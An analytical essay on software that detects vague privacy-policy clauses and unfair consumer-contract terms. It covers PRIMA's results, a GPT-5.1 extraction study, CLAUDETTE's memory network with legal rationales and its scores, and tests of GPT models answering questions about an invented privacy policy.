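PRIMA has put results from its labelled policies online. Its *Observatory* covers 30 policies from seven sectors, including social networks and finance. PRIMA's *Personal Data processed by Platforms* reports that 704 clauses about ordinary personal data were sufficiently informative and 2,082 were not. For specially protected data, such as information on health or religion, 6 clauses were sufficiently informative and 154 were not. These counts come from the project's annotation of the policies, so they are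 evidence about the companies, not the software's accuracy.

They also depend on a strict standard. Under PRIMA's rules, a company fails if it writes "such as" before its examples, even if they cover nearly everything it collects. A company might reply that a complete list would lengthen a policy that few people read. That defence is weakest for health data, where people have most reason to want the full list.

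The project has also released a prototype that assesses clauses on data categories, the purposes of processing and its legal basis. PRIMA publishes no accuracy figures with it. The conference slides still list purposes and legal bases as future work, so the scores from the 2024 study cover at most one of the prototype's three functions. PRIMA's *Project Overview* says that the teams used a five-month extension, to the end of February 2026, partly to evaluate more advanced language models.

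Another group, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), used a much stronger model on a far larger scale. *Decoding the Legalese* used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to extract statements about personal data from the privacy policies of 10,000 websites. Two of the researchers checked a sample and accepted 100 of 101 items of data and 400 of 405 statements about how companies handle them.

One label in their system, which marks whether a statement fails to make clear which data it covers, is close to PRIMA's idea of vagueness. The model and the first human checker agreed on this label in only 67% of cases. A second checker, who did not know which answer was whose, sided with the model in 62% of the disagreements. Scoring a good model against one person's labels may underrate it when the question is this open to interpretation.

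GPT-5.1 extracted and classified statements but did not judge whether they were lawful. The researchers checked only the statements the model found, so they did not measure how many it missed. A consumer organisation would need that figure before relying on such a system to report that a policy omits something the GDPR requires.

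## How should such software explain itself, and what is left to people?

According to Torroni and his co-authors, the software should give a legal reason for each warning and leave the decision to a lawyer. They built a system that shows such reasons, but in its published test the reasons were often wrong or missing, and no consumers took part.

### Why highlighted words are not enough

The original CLAUDETTE classifier relied heavily on phrases such as "sole discretion". Highlighting such a phrase would have shown users what triggered a warning, but not what was wrong with the clause.

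In *The Force Awakens*, Lippi and colleagues argue that the reasons why a clause is unfair "reside in the legislation", so a program needs an explicit model of the law to explain its output. Ordinary classifiers lack such a model because they learn from sentences that lawyers have marked as unfair without giving reasons. The paper therefore proposes combining machine learning with legal knowledge, for instance by joining a neural network to rules written in formal logic. One such rule might be that a clause is clearly unfair if it excludes liability for gross negligence. Lippi and colleagues expect the combination to improve detection as well as explanation.

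The second benefit is that legal reasons might help a program reach a judgement as well as justify it. *Deep Learning for Detecting and Explaining Unfairness in Consumer Contracts* (Lagioia, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2019), which Torroni co-wrote, points out that lawyers use reasons in both ways. They use them to decide what to look for when making a judgement, and to justify it afterwards.

Formal rules for unfairness are hard to write, however. In *Detecting and explaining unfairness in consumer contracts through memory networks* (2021), Ruggeri, Lagioia, Lippi and Torroni explain that lawyers' justifications are full of abstract concepts, unstated references and common sense. They therefore stored the justifications as ordinary English sentences, which they call legal rationales.

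Their example is a clause that lets a company end the contract. A program might report a "unilateral termination" clause "with 98.8 percent confidence", but a consumer would learn more from the rationale that the clause allows termination without stating the grounds for it.

### How the memory network works

A memory network is a neural network with a separate store of information that it can consult. Here the store, M, contains the rationales for one category of unfair term. The network handles each clause, q, in five steps:

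1. It turns the clause and every rationale into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. It compares the clause with each rationale, mᵢ, and calculates a similarity score, s(q, mᵢ).
3. It converts each score into a weight between 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies each rationale by its weight and adds up the results, which gives a single summary, c.
5. It attaches the summary to the clause and uses the two together, written q̃, to decide whether the clause is unfair.

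In symbols:

wᵢ = σ(s(q, mᵢ))

c = Σ wᵢ · mᵢ

q̃ = [q, c]

The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which calculates each weight independently. Several rationales can therefore have high weights at once, and a fair clause need not match any. The rationales with high weights serve as the explanation.

Four legal experts spent 18 months collecting and analysing the team's 100 contracts, which contain 21,063 sentences. The team covered five categories of term and left out three others because they were easy to detect and nearly always had the same rationale. The experts wrote between seven and 28 rationales for each category and linked every unfair clause to those that applied. One clause from the file-storage company Box excludes liability for almost everything and is linked to seven rationales.

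The researchers trained the network in two ways. In the first, called weak supervision, it had the list of rationales but not the experts' links, so it had to work out for itself which rationales were useful. In the second, strong supervision, it also learned from the links. A penalty applied whenever a correct rationale, m₊, did not outweigh an incorrect one, m₋, by a margin γ, which the team set at 0.5:

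L(m₊, m₋) = max(0, γ − σ(s(q, m₊)) + σ(s(q, m₋)))

If the correct rationale has a weight of 0.9 and the incorrect one 0.2, the penalty is zero. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.3. The training procedure averages the penalty over all such pairs for each clause, and then over the N clauses:

L_SS = (1/N) Σₙ [1 / (|M₊ⁿ| |M₋ⁿ|)] Σ Σ L(m₊, m₋)

Here M₊ⁿ and M₋ⁿ are the sets of correct and incorrect rationales for clause n. The researchers add this penalty, with an adjustable weight, to the usual penalty for wrong labels.

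For example, one Airbnb clause sends any dispute about the terms or the platform to binding arbitration. The experts had linked it to the rationale that arbitration is mandatory but with exceptions, such as for small claims. The strongly supervised network chose exactly that rationale, while the weakly supervised one chose none. For another clause, about removing features from a service, the weakly supervised network chose eight rationales and the strongly supervised one chose only the correct one.

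### Did the rationales improve detection?

The table shows F1 scores, as percentages, for each category. The "best without rationales" is whichever did best among the older CLAUDETTE method and two ordinary neural networks.

| Category | Unfair clauses | Best without rationales | Memory network, weak supervision | Memory network, strong supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 106 | 36.1 | 50.3 | 52.6 |
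| Changing the contract | 344 | 67.3 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Removing content | 216 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.6 |
| Limiting liability | 629 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| Ending the contract | 420 | 63.6 | 66.4 | 66.6 |

The gain on arbitration is large. Arbitration was the rarest category, and Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that the rationales made up for the shortage of examples. In three other categories the memory network scored two or three points higher than the older method, and on changes to the contract it scored slightly lower. In the 2019 pilot by Lagioia and colleagues, which covered only liability clauses, the memory network scored 64.3 and the older method 63.7.

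But the rationales may not have caused the improvement. On termination clauses, the weakly supervised network used no rationales for any unfair clause, by the researchers' count, and still scored 66.4, almost three points above the best system without rationales and about the same as with strong supervision. Something else about the network, such as its design or tuning, must explain most of that gain. On arbitration clauses, it used rationales for only 29% of the unfair clauses but still achieved most of the improvement.

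A better comparison would be the same network with its memory empty or filled with irrelevant sentences. If the scores stayed the same, they would not depend on the legal content of the rationales.

### Does the explanation show why the program decided?

A high weight does not prove that the network relied on a rationale. In the last step the network receives both the clause and the summary of the rationales, so it can classify the clause from its wording alone. Strong supervision trains the network to pick the rationales that the experts would pick, but does not ensure that the label depends on them. Removing the top rationale and checking whether the label changed would test this, but Ruggeri and colleagues report no such test.

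An explanation can still be useful to a lawyer, though, even if it does not reveal how the program works. If the program's stated reason is that a clause allows termination without notice, she can check this by reading the clause. But she needs the reason to be correct, and the results on this are mixed.

The next table gives the results with strong supervision. The last column shows how often a program would be right if it ignored the clause and always gave the most common rationale in the category.

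| Category | Unfair clauses for which the network used a rationale | Top rationale correct, when used | Commonest rationale correct, all unfair clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 55% | 74% | 70% |
| Changing the contract | 87% | 85% | 84% |
| Removing content | 15% | 38% | 55% |
| Limiting liability | 17% | 32% | 68% |
| Ending the contract | 100% | 39% | 39% |

Strong supervision clearly helped. For clauses on changes to the contract, it raised the share of correct top rationales from 21% to 85%. But the network offered no explanation for more than four-fifths of the unfair liability clauses, and when it did offer one, its first choice was wrong about two times in three. Across all the unfair clauses in each category, its top rationale was correct no more often than the most common rationale would have been if given every time. That is a low standard, since the same rationale for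 every clause would be a poor explanation.

The rationales also fall short of the original aim. Most describe what a clause provides, for example that the company is not liable for lost data, without citing an article of the directive or a judgment, or explaining why the provision tilts the contract against the consumer. The Airbnb rationale even mentions exceptions that make the clause less harsh. Most consumers, unlike a consumer lawyer, cannot fill in the missing legal step.

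The researchers also did not test the explanations on consumers. Ruggeri and colleagues mention an initial qualitative evaluation with legal experts, but the only results they publish under that heading are the two worked examples above. They still added explanations to the public CLAUDETTE website.

Large language models can now write a fluent legal reason for any clause on request, so the difficulty is finding out whether the reason is right. The University of Bologna's *Final Conference* (2026) programme lists a talk on 23 January 2026 in which Bologna researchers, not including Torroni, presented a framework for assessing both the facts and the reasoning in language models' answers to legal questions. That distinction would also be useful for unfair terms, since a program may describe a clause accurately and still draw the wrong legal conclusion.

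### Longer privacy policies for machines to read

A company's own documents can be opaque too, and better software cannot fix that if the information is missing. *No More Trade-Offs. GPT and Fully Informative Privacy Policies* (2024), by Pałka, Lippi, Sartor, Lagioia and Rūta Liepiņa, proposes a change in the law. Torroni was not a co-author.

The GDPR requires privacy policies to be complete, but also concise and easy to understand. These aims conflict for human readers, and Torroni and his co-authors say the conflict gives companies an excuse for leaving things out. They want the law to insist on completeness and relax the demand for simplicity, since language models can now summarise long documents and answer questions about them.

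They wrote a policy of this kind for Orderoo, an invented food delivery company. It lists every use of each type of data, with the legal basis and storage period, and names every recipient. The entry for the customer's email address gives seven purposes, from resetting a password to profiling, and four recipients. The same information can go into a spreadsheet with a row for each purpose.

In autumn 2023 the team pasted the text version into ChatGPT and asked six questions about it. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each with a short and a long prompt, and repeated every test ten times. Both models always answered three of the questions correctly: what data Orderoo processes, what it uses the email address for, and whether it shares data with insurers (it does not). The others caused trouble:

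- GPT-3.5 never gave a complete list of the data shared with Facebook, while GPT-4 always did.
- Asked who receives the customer's location, GPT-4 sometimes added a company that receives all the other types of data but not that one.
- Asked which data Orderoo processes on the basis of consent, and why, GPT-3.5 failed every time. GPT-4 succeeded in four runs out of ten with the short prompt and two out of ten with the long one, although the long prompt told it not to omit anything.

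Pałka and colleagues considered this promising. Both models are now outdated, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the kind of error still matters. Most of the wrong answers were incomplete. A customer who wants to withdraw her consent needs the full list, and she can't tell from the answer whether anything is missing. To check, she would have to read the policy, which the reform would have made longer and harder to read.

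The researchers planned to link answers to the relevant passages, which would help users catch false statements but not omissions. Their spreadsheet is a better safeguard. GPT-4 failed the consent question in most runs, but anyone could answer it without a language model by filtering the spreadsheet's legal-basis column. If the law required the spreadsheet as well as a short summary for human readers, consumers would get the complete information without having to trust a chatbot.

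At PRIMA's final conference, Torroni co-presented slides by Lagioia and colleagues that repeat a question from the 2024 paper with a different song: which companies will know that I just listened to this, and what will they use the data for? But the slides do not repeat the proposal to relax the demand for simplicity. They list the length and complexity of privacy policies among the problems, and PRIMA's standard still requires clear language as well as complete information. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the proposal to Torroni.

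### What is left to lawyers?

Torroni and his co-authors want lawyers to judge what the software finds. In the crawler scenario, Lippi and colleagues say the software would not replace lawyers, who could concentrate on the "difficult and creative tasks" of assessing its findings. PRIMA's stated aim is more ambitious: a "trustworthy automated assessment" of whether clauses comply with data protection law. Its prototype could still fit the same division of work if a lawyer reviews the result.

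People also do much of the work before the software runs. Lawyers decide which categories to cover, label the examples and write the rationales. Some of these choices are provisional, such as treating every clause on unilateral changes as potentially unfair. If the EU Court of Justice rules on the question, somebody will have to revise the labels and retrain the program.

The lab's work on court decisions divides the work between software and people in a similar way. In ADELE, a European project for which the lab did the argument mining, the software picks out the claims in a judgment and the reasons for them. POLINE deals with principles of law in judgments on value added tax. Software that finds an argument in an earlier judgment can save a lawyer or judge a lot of reading, but they still have to decide whether the argument is sound and applies to the current case.

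This arrangement works only if the lawyer really checks. Ruggeri and colleagues cite research in which explanations strongly influenced users' confidence in a system's recommendations. They present this as a reason to provide explanations, but a convincing rationale might also lead a busy lawyer to accept a false alarm. An agency could guard against that by having a second lawyer review a sample of the flagged clauses without seeing the rationales. If the sample also included clauses that the software had passed as fair, the agency would learn what the software was missing.

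### Who checks a warning that goes straight to a consumer?

In the app that Lippi and colleagues imagine, nobody checks the software's output. Their division of work between software and lawyers does not cover this case, unless the lawyer at the agency that receives a complaint from the app counts as the check.

How much this matters depends on what the user does next. If the app wrongly sends an arbitration opt-out to a company whose contract has no arbitration clause, the mistake does her almost no harm. A needless complaint mainly wastes the agency's time. But if she stops paying a cancellation fee because the app labelled the clause unfair, and a court later upholds it, she may owe the fee and legal costs. An app could reasonably send the opt-out by itself, but it should advise her to speak to a consumer organisation before she stops paying the fee.

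Rationales could help users here or mislead them. Finding out which will take experiments, and other researchers have begun to run them. *PRISMe* (2025) presents a browser extension that uses a language model to assess privacy policies. Its developers tested it with 22 people from varied backgrounds to find out how well users understood the information and whether the tool suited everyday use. A similar study of CLAUDETTE could deliberately include some wrong rationales and record how many users noticed.

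Terms of service are standard contracts, so a consumer organisation's lawyers could also check the flagged clauses once and let the app show the result to everyone who accepts the same terms. The experts found 2,346 unfair sentences in their 100 contracts, so at CLAUDETTE's accuracy the lawyers would have to review roughly that many flags to cover 100 major platforms. After that, they would need to review only new or altered clauses. The app could still show warnings for contracts that no lawyer had reviewed, as long as it told users that nobody had checked those warnings.
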